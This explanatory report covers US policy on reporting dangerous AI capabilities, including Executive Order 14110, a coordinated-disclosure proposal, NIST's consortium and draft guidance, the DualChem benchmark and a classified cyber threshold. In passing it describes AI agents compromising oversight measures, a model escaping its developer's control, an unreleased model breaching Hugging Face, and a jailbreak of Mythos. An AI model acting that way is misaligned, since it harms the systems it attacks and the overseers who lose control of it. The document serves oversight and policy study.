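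## A proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities to the US government

OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about Astra in August 2026. An executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 would probably have required the developer of such a model to do so.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order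 gives three examples of what such a model might do:

- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block their use. The order doesn't explain how its drafters chose the three examples.

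The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results on four subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These subjects differed from those in the order's definition, which included nuclear weapons and deception but not self-replication.

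In practice, the reporting requirement depended on the amount of computation used in training rather than on either list. Until Commerce set other technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. Every quarter, companies would have notified BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months.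 BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

Because of that legal basis, BIS had to justify safety reporting as a matter of defence supply. It reasoned that makers of military equipment would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to know about the models' dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies who used them.

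President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). It is unclear what became of the proposed rule. Some states have since passed their own reporting laws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a federal order issued in June of that year, relies on a voluntary framework.

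### Borrowing from software security

Even while the order was in force, it didn't settle who would read a company's report that its model could do something dangerous, or what they would do next. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues) proposed an answer in June 2024. Its six authors wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as an independent proposal with no legal effect. They drafted a design from existing literature, then interviewed 66 people from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities, revising the design as they received criticism. They made the final choices themselves, and taking part didn't mean an interviewee endorsed the result.

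Software security already has a routine for a similar problem. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can publish it, which alerts attackers, or keep quiet, which leaves users exposed. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, sometimes through a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The public usually learns of the flaw once a fix is available.

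The comparison isn't exact, because a software maker can usually repair its own product, but an AI developer can't remove a capability so neatly, and other companies may soon build models with the same capability. Those who most need the warning are often third parties, such as a power company whose systems the model could attack or a firm that sells synthetic DNA. Early disclosure gives them time to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

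The proposal has three roles. A finder is whoever first identifies a dangerous capability, usually the developer but sometimes a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which sorts reports by subject and urgency and forwards the important ones. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI companies, and others such as cloud providers.

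The coordinator would cost an estimated $8 million or so a year, enough for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most reports were expected to come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every quarter. Ten companies reporting on five capabilities each quarter would produce 200 reports a year. Each report would identify the model, state how much computing power went into training it, and describe every relevant evaluation, its results and the developer's safeguards.

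### Four gaps and a vague definition

O'Brien and colleagues found four gaps in the American system as it stood in 2024:

- Evaluation: tests were unreliable and hard to transfer from one company's model to another's, and experts didn't agree on which capabilities were dangerous.
- Reporting: companies and researchers had reasons to stay silent, including fear of leaks and legal trouble, and there was no obvious office to contact.
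- Coordination: BIS received the mandatory reports but wasn't equipped to pass them around the government. Its legal authority was also doubtful, because officials had previously used that part of the Defense Production Act only for limited surveys of the defence industry.
- Defence: for some risks, no agency was clearly responsible for responding.

The proposal assumes that usable tests exist and will improve, and it includes no plan to close the evaluation gap. That is a large assumption because every later step depends on the finder having measured the right thing.

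Wording accounts for part of that gap. Many interviewees volunteered that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and O'Brien and colleagues describe this as one of the strongest points of agreement they found. They used the executive order's definition because there was no standard one, but argued that it needed work.

A vague definition can lead to too many reports or too few. Suppose a company finds that its model gives novices some help with one laboratory step. The order's test is whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier for non-experts, but nobody has specified how much that is. If the law penalizes companies for not reporting, the company's lawyers will want to report this result and every other doubtful one, and the coordinator will have to search through them all for the serious cases. The proposal cites the trouble that the main US hotline for child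 sexual abuse material has had in managing its reports. But if the law protects only reports that fit the definition, the lawyers may advise against reporting the result, since the company could reveal something damaging and then find that the protection doesn't apply.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a better definition would specify the level at which a risk becomes serious, cover manipulation and model autonomy, and take account of defensive uses. It might include a model's harmful tendencies as well as its abilities.

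### Who defines and who responds

The proposal has different groups write the definitions and respond to reports. NIST would bring together developers, agencies and outside researchers, including its own AI safety consortium, to write a common language for reports and agree on when officials should escalate them. If NIST didn't lead this, the Frontier Model Forum or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute could.

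Agencies would lead the groups that respond, which O'Brien and colleagues call "working groups". These would be standing teams of officials, companies and civil society organisations that check whether a reported capability is real, plan for it and carry out the response. They are quite different from a group that meets to draft a list. Congress or the president would appoint the leads.

| Subject of the report | Proposed lead |
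|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyber-offence | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception, persuasion and political strategy | CISA |
| Model autonomy | A team inside the coordinator's office |

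Reports of very severe threats, such as those that could kill hundreds of people, would go to the president and the National Security Council.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because an agency that had to act on every report might be tempted to define the reporting duty narrowly. A standards body can write a careful threshold, but it can't protect a power grid. The two jobs would still overlap a little, because the response groups would also help improve the reporting standards.

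### What a triage scheme might look like

O'Brien and colleagues want the drafting effort to produce an equivalent of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for software flaws that the Software Engineering Institute developed and CISA uses. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, such as how serious its technical effects are, whether attackers could automate its use and how badly it could affect the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. They prefer SSVC to a system that scores a flaw's severity out of ten, because the scores are subjective and don't always help people decide what to do.

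The proposal doesn't include the decision tree for AI capabilities. A simple version, invented here as an example, could base its three decisions on the worst plausible harm, the skill a user needs and who has access to the model.

| Worst plausible harm | Skill needed | Who has access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Any | Developer only | Track |
| Limited | Expert | Public | Track |
| Limited | Novice | Public | Attend |
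| Severe | Expert | Developer only | Attend |
| Severe | Novice | Developer only | Act |
| Severe | Any | Public | Act |

Here "Track" means the coordinator files the report and watches for changes. "Attend" means the lead agency checks the finding and prepares countermeasures. "Act" means the agency and the developer respond immediately and inform senior officials.

The tree is only useful if everyone means the same thing by "severe". O'Brien and colleagues warn that some people might rate a capability as high if it could cause ten expected deaths, and others only if it could cause 1,000. For an unreleased model that could help novices cause about 100 deaths, the decision is to act if severe harm starts at ten deaths, but the coordinator files the report if it starts at 1,000. To avoid this inconsistency, the drafters would have to agree on rough orders of magnitude, though not precise numbers,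 before the first report arrived.

### A cyber capability from discovery to response

The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a leading company tests its model partway through training and finds a sharp increase in the model's ability to discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA as the lead for cyber threats. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts its deployment.

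In the longer response, federal agencies and the company use the model to search for flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that operators can patch them, and the government imposes security requirements on AI developers to prevent theft. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, with little effect.

This is a favourable case. The company finds the capability first and reports it promptly, one agency clearly has responsibility, operators install the patches, and the rival is a year behind. If the lead were only two months, much of the defensive work might be unfinished when the attack came.

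Events in 2026 resembled the first half of the story. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how Anthropic, worried by the hacking skills of its Mythos 5 model, slowed the release and gave defenders controlled access through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. On 12 June the government nevertheless forced the company to take down Mythos and a safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). It restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government.

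Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Her account supports the case for a standing channel between companies and government. But a clearinghouse might not have settled the dispute, because the two sides apparently disagreed about how serious the finding was. They would also have needed an agreed threshold of the kind O'Brien and colleagues wanted NIST to produce.

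### The request to Congress

Three of the proposal's authors turned it into a short memo for Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), which the Federation of American Scientists published on 26 June 2024. The longer paper had found no obvious office to act as coordinator and compared four candidates, including CISA and NIST's AI Safety Institute, the government testing centre later renamed CAISI. The memo chose BIS, which already received reports under the executive order.

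Kraprayoon and colleagues mainly asked Congress to fund the coordinator, require developers to report to it, and assign agencies to lead the response groups. The reporting duty would start at 10^26 operations, a threshold that could be changed as training methods and society's defences changed. The common language for reports appears only in the memo's questions and answers, as something NIST or the Frontier Model Forum could work on. That was a questionable choice, because the interviewees had complained strongly about definitions, and companies would have had to report "dual-use capabilities" before anyone had settled what the phrase covered.

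The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting requirements, which happened seven months later. As a fallback, it suggested voluntary agreements in which a company promises to report accurately and the government promises to keep the reports secure and use them only for agreed purposes.

Kraprayoon and colleagues also wanted reports on capabilities, not just incidents, because a capability report might prevent harm that an incident report would only record afterward. They judged that the models of 2024 posed no immediate concern of this kind, so they proposed a small "fire alarm" system that Congress could expand later.

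### Reporting the early signs

A system for reporting dangerous capabilities is good at catching sudden jumps in a model's abilities. But several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried that abilities might grow so gradually that no single step seems worth reporting. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a paper by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, offers one way to deal with this. It proposes that developers report the components of a dangerous capability before the whole capability appears. Pistillo's suggestion that standards bodies agree on a list of such components is based on the same idea.

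Apollo defines a precursory capability as a skill a model needs before it can perform a more dangerous action. It arranges these skills in zones that run from basic abilities to an unacceptable "red line". In a cyber example, a model might first learn to spot flaws in source code, then to write working exploits, and then to combine several exploits to get through a defended network. A developer would report each skill when it first noticed it, before deploying the model, to an AI safety institute or a similar body such as the EU's AI Office. That body would protect the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and would warn its counterparts in other countries if their security was good enough.

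This would give defenders more time than a single threshold does. It would also produce more reports, and the earliest ones would be weak evidence of danger, because a model that can spot flaws in code is mainly a useful programming tool. Apollo's definition may also be hard to apply, because if a model can reach the same dangerous result by several routes, few of the skills along any one route are strictly necessary. A list of components would therefore need to be drafted as carefully as the thresholds it was meant to improve.

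### Sending secrets in both directions

In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, information flows mostly from companies to the government. Hersman argues that companies also need information from the government. A developer that wants to block weapons work has to guess how real attackers behave, because the best evidence is classified. The government sees little of what suspicious users ask the models to do.

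She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from both sides would share this material. The centre would run classified evaluations of models, collect companies' reports of suspicious behaviour and judge whether publishing certain scientific data would be dangerous. It would start with biological risks, since cyber threats already have better channels. She bases the idea on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several intelligence agencies. Few company employees would get full clearance, so the centre would also write less sensitive versions of its findings for wider use.

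Hersman cites related 2026 proposals from three other think tanks, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which now favours a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risk. The similarity of these proposals suggests that the coordination gap of 2024 remained in 2026.

### Leaks, antitrust and liability

Companies fear that a government office would leak their secrets. O'Brien and colleagues would use the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to shield the reports from public records requests. They would also leave out model architecture, training data and training methods, the details a competitor would most want. But the reports would still include evaluation results, which could help a thief choose a model to steal. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest sending reports to a whole response group at once, by mailing list or something more secure. This would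 speed up the response but increase the number of people who could leak a report. The proposed biology group, for example, consists of a lead department and 16 other bodies, five of which would belong to every response group.

Antitrust law becomes a problem when competitors share information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that exchanging information about cyber threats would not normally break the law. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this assurance extends to evaluation results, which may reveal how good a company's next product is. They want the two agencies to clarify this. Hersman suggests that her centre could pool anonymised data so that companies don't exchange it directly. Reporting only to the government should raise fewer antitrust problems.

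Liability is a harder problem. A tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving or mishandling them, although the law on this is unsettled. Hersman adds that a company could break export-control rules by passing on technical findings about weapons, so saying nothing is safer. She wants legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, and strict limits on using that information for punishment or law enforcement.

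O'Brien and colleagues are less consistent on this point. They want companies to be able to report without risking regulatory liability, but they also want penalties for failing to report, and they would include the Justice Department in every response group for matters that might lead to prosecution. A company's lawyers would see that reporting still carried legal risk. Hersman's approach would probably encourage more openness, but officials might learn of reckless conduct and be unable to act on it. Congress would have to decide how much enforcement to give up in return for better information.

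### Risks that no agency owns

The defence gap is widest for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as long-term planning, self-replication and acquiring money. Health officials already deal with disease and CISA with cyberattacks, but no agency is already responsible for handling a model that escapes its developer's control. O'Brien and colleagues assign this job to the coordinator until a more suitable body can take over, and the only specialist offices they list to help are two from the Treasury.

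Under this arrangement, a small office would lead the response to one of the least understood risks, on a budget meant for sorting reports and checking compliance. The proposal says the developer would often have to act first in such a case, because it can contain the model or shut it down. That is realistic, but the response would then depend on the company whose controls had just failed.

Real cases may not fit a single category. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. The proposal assigns cyberattacks to CISA, but this attacker was an AI system, so the breach would also have been a matter for the autonomy team. Officials would first have had to decide which of the two was in charge.

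## The NIST consortium and its task groups

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead the drafting of better definitions. NIST already had a large consortium of companies, universities, non-profit groups and public bodies that work on how to measure AI systems. NIST is a standards agency, so neither it nor the consortium can order an AI company to do anything.

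NIST (2023) invited applications to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in a Federal Register notice in November 2023, and had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January. The consortium launched in early 2024 with about 200 members and later grew to more than 280. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, its members include state and local governments, non-profit groups, and large developers such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These developers therefore have a say in how their own models should be tested.

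The original consortium had five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It also had a task group on chemical and biological security. Members were supposed to develop guidelines and measurement methods, not decide which capabilities are dangerous.

### What members sign and what they can decide

Any organisation with relevant technical skills can apply to join the consortium, including foreign ones, but individuals can't. The applicant sends a letter describing the expertise, products, data or models it would contribute. NIST warns applicants to leave out trade secrets, because it won't treat anything in the letter as proprietary. It then screens the applicants and accepts them on a first-come, first-served basis. This keeps the consortium open but doesn't balance companies against independent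 researchers.

Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement must name every person who contributes, even informally or for a short time. To add someone, an organisation must amend the agreement, and the new person can't take part until NIST has signed the amendment.

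NIST's membership rules don't mention any vote. Members can offer drafts, data and criticism, but NIST apparently decides what to publish under its own name. NIST alone would also decide who joins any separate groups for national-security research, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

### The 2026 reorganisation

On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and refocused it on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. NIST said much of the earlier work would continue and expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a wider move away from "safety" under President Trump. A year earlier, the administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute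 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

NIST announced six task groups:

- AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation writes "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards that private standards bodies can take up.
- Annotation for AI Risks and Validity helps to build a tool kit for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing.
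- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
- AI Documentation Cards produces templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- Chemical and Biological Security, restarted from the old consortium, shares insights on ways to measure and evaluate AI in those fields.

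Only the last group deals mainly with a dangerous capability. NIST asked it to discuss measurement but not to list what to measure, which biologists have done elsewhere. In May, neither cyber-offence nor loss of control had its own group.

The zero drafts may matter most in the long run, because a law or contract could later refer to a standard that began as a zero draft. NIST passes a draft to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it, so the consortium can only start that process.

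NIST then began work on loss of control. In May it had held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its report on the event included a plan for Task Group 8, on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by itself, such as running code. According to MeriTalk, the group is for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. Its membership is narrower than the consortium's and probably consists mostly of the leading developers and their testers.

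By October, members of Task Group 8 had commented on voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. An executive order had also directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). ExecutiveGov therefore calls the consortium the NIST SI Consortium, and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

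NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents, without being told to by their operator or an attacker, take significant actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or measures for human oversight. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should voluntarily report such incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA still applies.

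Under this definition, a control incident is an event, not a capability, so a developer has nothing to report if it finds in testing that its model could escape but the model has never tried to.

### Complaints about secrecy

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But when NIST announced the new name in 2026, FedScoop reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it was unclear what the members had been doing for two years.

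NIST doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly, but it had published at least one result. In January 2025, about 140 experts attended a consortium workshop on the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers, code interpreters and digital wallets. They discussed how to sort these tools into categories, so that developers and researchers could describe what an agent can do and report flaws in the same terms. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* summarised the discussion in August.

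The participants raised seven ways to classify the tools, including by the harm they could cause, by how much freedom the agent has in using them, and by how easily someone can monitor their use. They didn't choose one. NIST published two examples based on their ideas. One sorts tools by whether they help a model to perceive, reason or act. The other sorts them by whether they can change things or only read them, and by whether they operate in a trusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent that controls a computer on the open internet can both make changes, but the second is more exposed to material that an attacker may have planted.

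This vocabulary is useful, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted something similar for reports of dangerous capabilities. But outsiders can't learn from it what the five working groups discussed or concluded. The 2026 agreement may make this harder to find out. It limits members to one approved statement about their participation, that they are collaborating with NIST on measurement. Members may also repost NIST's announcements and send draft opinion articles to NIST for clearance.

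Some confidentiality is reasonable, because companies may speak more frankly in private and publishing a discussion of how to test for chemical weapons skills could be dangerous. These reasons hardly justify secrecy about documentation templates. If the consortium produces a definition or test, outsiders may be unable to tell which members argued for it or what objections NIST rejected.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and the testing agreements

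In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute also set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of the government's own experts, which it chaired. MeriTalk reported at the time that the first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including the NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health.

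The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other subjects. The company lists described earlier have no category for conventional military capabilities, but some include deception and self-replication, which NIST did not name as subjects when it launched the taskforce. The subjects seem to follow the responsibilities of the agencies taking part. NIST asked the agencies to develop new evaluations and benchmarks, assess national-security risks together and carry out red-teaming exercises.

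CAISI gets models to test through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released to the public.

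Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, much as OpenAI's own evaluators use versions that almost never refuse. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which the government needs for its classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

| | Consortium | TRAINS Taskforce | Testing agreements |
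|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | NIST and more than 280 outside organisations | Federal agencies and national laboratories | The testing centre and individual developers |
| Main work | Sharing methods, drafting and commenting on guidance | Designing tests, assessing risks, red-teaming | Testing models before and after release |
| Models available | Any that members contribute | Those the testing centre evaluates | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards |
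| Likely result | Guidance and draft standards | Expert advice within government | Voluntary changes by the developer |

The consortium has the wider range of opinion, but the people with access to classified information and unreleased models work mostly outside it. A university chemist in the consortium could suggest a good test and never learn how an unreleased model performed on it.

### Draft guidance on misuse

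NIST's most detailed account of how developers should identify dangerous capabilities is a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), which the AI Safety Institute released for public comment in summer 2024. The draft took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order. Its guidelines would have been voluntary.

Under the draft, a developer first writes threat profiles, also called threat models, and should consider asking outside experts what the profiles leave out. It then estimates how much successful misuse would harm the public, and how much the model would help an attacker compared with other tools. For example, a developer might describe a small criminal group that wants to break into hospital networks, ask security specialists to correct the description, and compare what the group could do with the model to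 what it could do with existing software.

The draft recommends a method for finding capabilities of concern but leaves the developer to decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable. The developer chooses test tasks for each threat profile and documents its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It should release the model only if the estimated risk is within its limit, then watch for misuse and publish regular reports.

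NIST admitted in the draft that isolated tests give a poor idea of how likely or severe real harm would be. Comments on the draft show that many other questions were also unsettled.

In a response also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues welcomed the draft but found its scope unclear. The five researchers worked at the think tank GovAI but were giving their own views. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks. But because the definition didn't specify how well a model had to perform at dangerous tasks, a cautious company might treat a harmless model as covered.

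They suggested naming some clear cases. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably count, and models that handle only images would not. They thought NIST should leave some ambiguity between those cases, because nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous. They also wanted the guidance to mention biological design tools, which are specialised models that can still be dangerous.

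Their other main objection was that the draft based the release decision on a risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable for that and preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also recommended this in 2024, but two people worked on both documents, so the agreement isn't independent support. Schuett and colleagues conceded that no best practices exist for setting capability thresholds and that most developers seem to use a somewhat unstructured process.

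For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to have a safety framework and to write a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To write one, a developer would have to explain why its test results justify releasing the model, which a list of completed tests doesn't require.

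The Frontier Model Forum (2024) was also broadly supportive. It asked NIST to state explicitly that developers should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. It also asked for clearer guidance on which outside experts to consult. For biological threats, it suggested people with laboratory experience, such as microbiologists and virologists.

The Forum disagreed most sharply about publication. It warned that detailed descriptions of tests could help attackers and that published questions could end up in the training data of later models, which would make the tests useless. It proposed releasing some questions and hiding the rest. The argument is sound, though the Forum's members would benefit from disclosing less. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report more, including estimates of misuse risk before a release. But they wanted some of this to go directly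 to the government, so NIST could have accepted both suggestions.

The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the system built around it. A company may add filters or extra instructions that make its product safer than the model alone. Evaluators could miss what the model can do if they test only the product, or how well the safeguards work if they test only the model.

GovAI belonged to the consortium, and Schuett was in its safety and security working group. He and his colleagues still commented publicly on the text, as any outsider could, which suggests that members had limited control over it.

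NIST published a revised draft of AI 800-1 in January 2025, shortly before President Trump revoked the executive order that had supplied the draft's central definition. It is unclear whether the agency still intends to finish the document. Work on it isn't among the tasks NIST gave the consortium in May 2026.

### Stating what a benchmark measures

In January 2026, CAISI released a later, narrower draft, AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. It covers automated benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks that a computer can give to a model and score. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says that evaluators should first write down which capability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document what the benchmark measures, and whether that is the capability itself or a proxy for it.

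A model's score on written questions about viruses directly measures how well it answers them. The score is only a proxy for how well the model could help a beginner in a laboratory, since the beginner may misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to use it. Two companies could report the same score, and one might conclude that its model knows biology while the other concludes that its model is dangerous. AI 800-2 would at least require each company to explain how it got from the score to the conclusion.

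The draft also recommends reporting statistical uncertainty and avoiding claims beyond what the benchmark covers. Internet access during a test needs particular care, because a model might find the answers online. CAISI considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with answers that evaluators can check, and less suited to tests that involve people, so these benchmarks can't replace human uplift trials.

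### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is an example of a concern turned into a test. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released it in October 2026 after working with CAISSI. Their partnership, also a CRADA, began in February 2025 and was separate from the consortium's task groups. The government can therefore develop a test with one company without involving the other members.

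The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with, as Scale's Max Fenkell explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The concern was that a model could help a novice use chemistry to do harm. Existing benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests. Scale wanted realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, because a person with bad intentions may ask the same question as a student or an industrial chemist.

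Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one.

Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous each question was often differed from the experts' ratings, and even when a model recognised a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit.

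These are Scale's own figures, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that the government needs more tests. Fenkell said Scale could repeat the process in any field the government cares about. Still, the question set is large enough to make the main difference in accuracy fairly convincing. For a model that answers half of 600 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The best models' lead of 17 points, or about 100 questions, is much larger than that. A lead of two or three points could easily be chance. So could larger differences within a single area of chemistry, because the margin for 100 questions would be about ten points.

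Interpreting the scores is harder. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but accuracy on written questions is only a proxy for that. Measuring uplift directly would require a human uplift trial. If a search engine gives a novice most of the same answers, a score of 67% may represent little added danger, though even 50% could be serious if the answers missing from the search results cover the step where most attempts fail.

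The results on refusals are easier to interpret because they directly describe how the models behave. They suggest that developers can't rely on a model's own refusals to block dangerous chemistry. But refusing every dual-use question would also turn away chemists with good reasons to ask, so a higher refusal rate wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

Scale keeps the test data private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model might do well on a benchmark about weapons of mass destruction because it had memorised the test. Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy in that respect, but makes it harder for outside chemists to check whether the questions are good and the expert ratings are sensible.

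Scale hasn't announced a score at which a model becomes dangerous, and no safeguard or reporting duty depends on the result. Fenkell said the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. CAISSI could test the unreleased models it receives with DualChem and warn a developer about a worrying score, but under current agreements the developer would decide what to do.

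## The classified US threshold for cyber capabilities

DualChem has no danger threshold, but the US government has a classified one for cyber capabilities. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model.

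### From Mythos to the order

The order followed the discovery that AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs, faster than defenders could fix them. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Anthropic delayed the model's release and shared Claude Mythos Preview with 150 major cyber defence organisations so they could patch the flaws first.

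White House officials also wanted early access to such models, and by the start of May they were considering a review system. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting but could use existing bodies such as CAISI and CISA for a voluntary version. Later that month the plan was voluntary, and Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cyber agency, might test models in classified settings.

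One draft suggested a 90-day review, while some companies wanted about 14 days, according to a CNN report relayed in New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). Trump rejected the 90-day version hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order allows 30 days. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led opposition to the earlier text, said this would let American companies take part without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense).

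### What the order says

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to build the system: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. NIST therefore has only an advisory role in designing the test, although it houses the government's AI testing centre.

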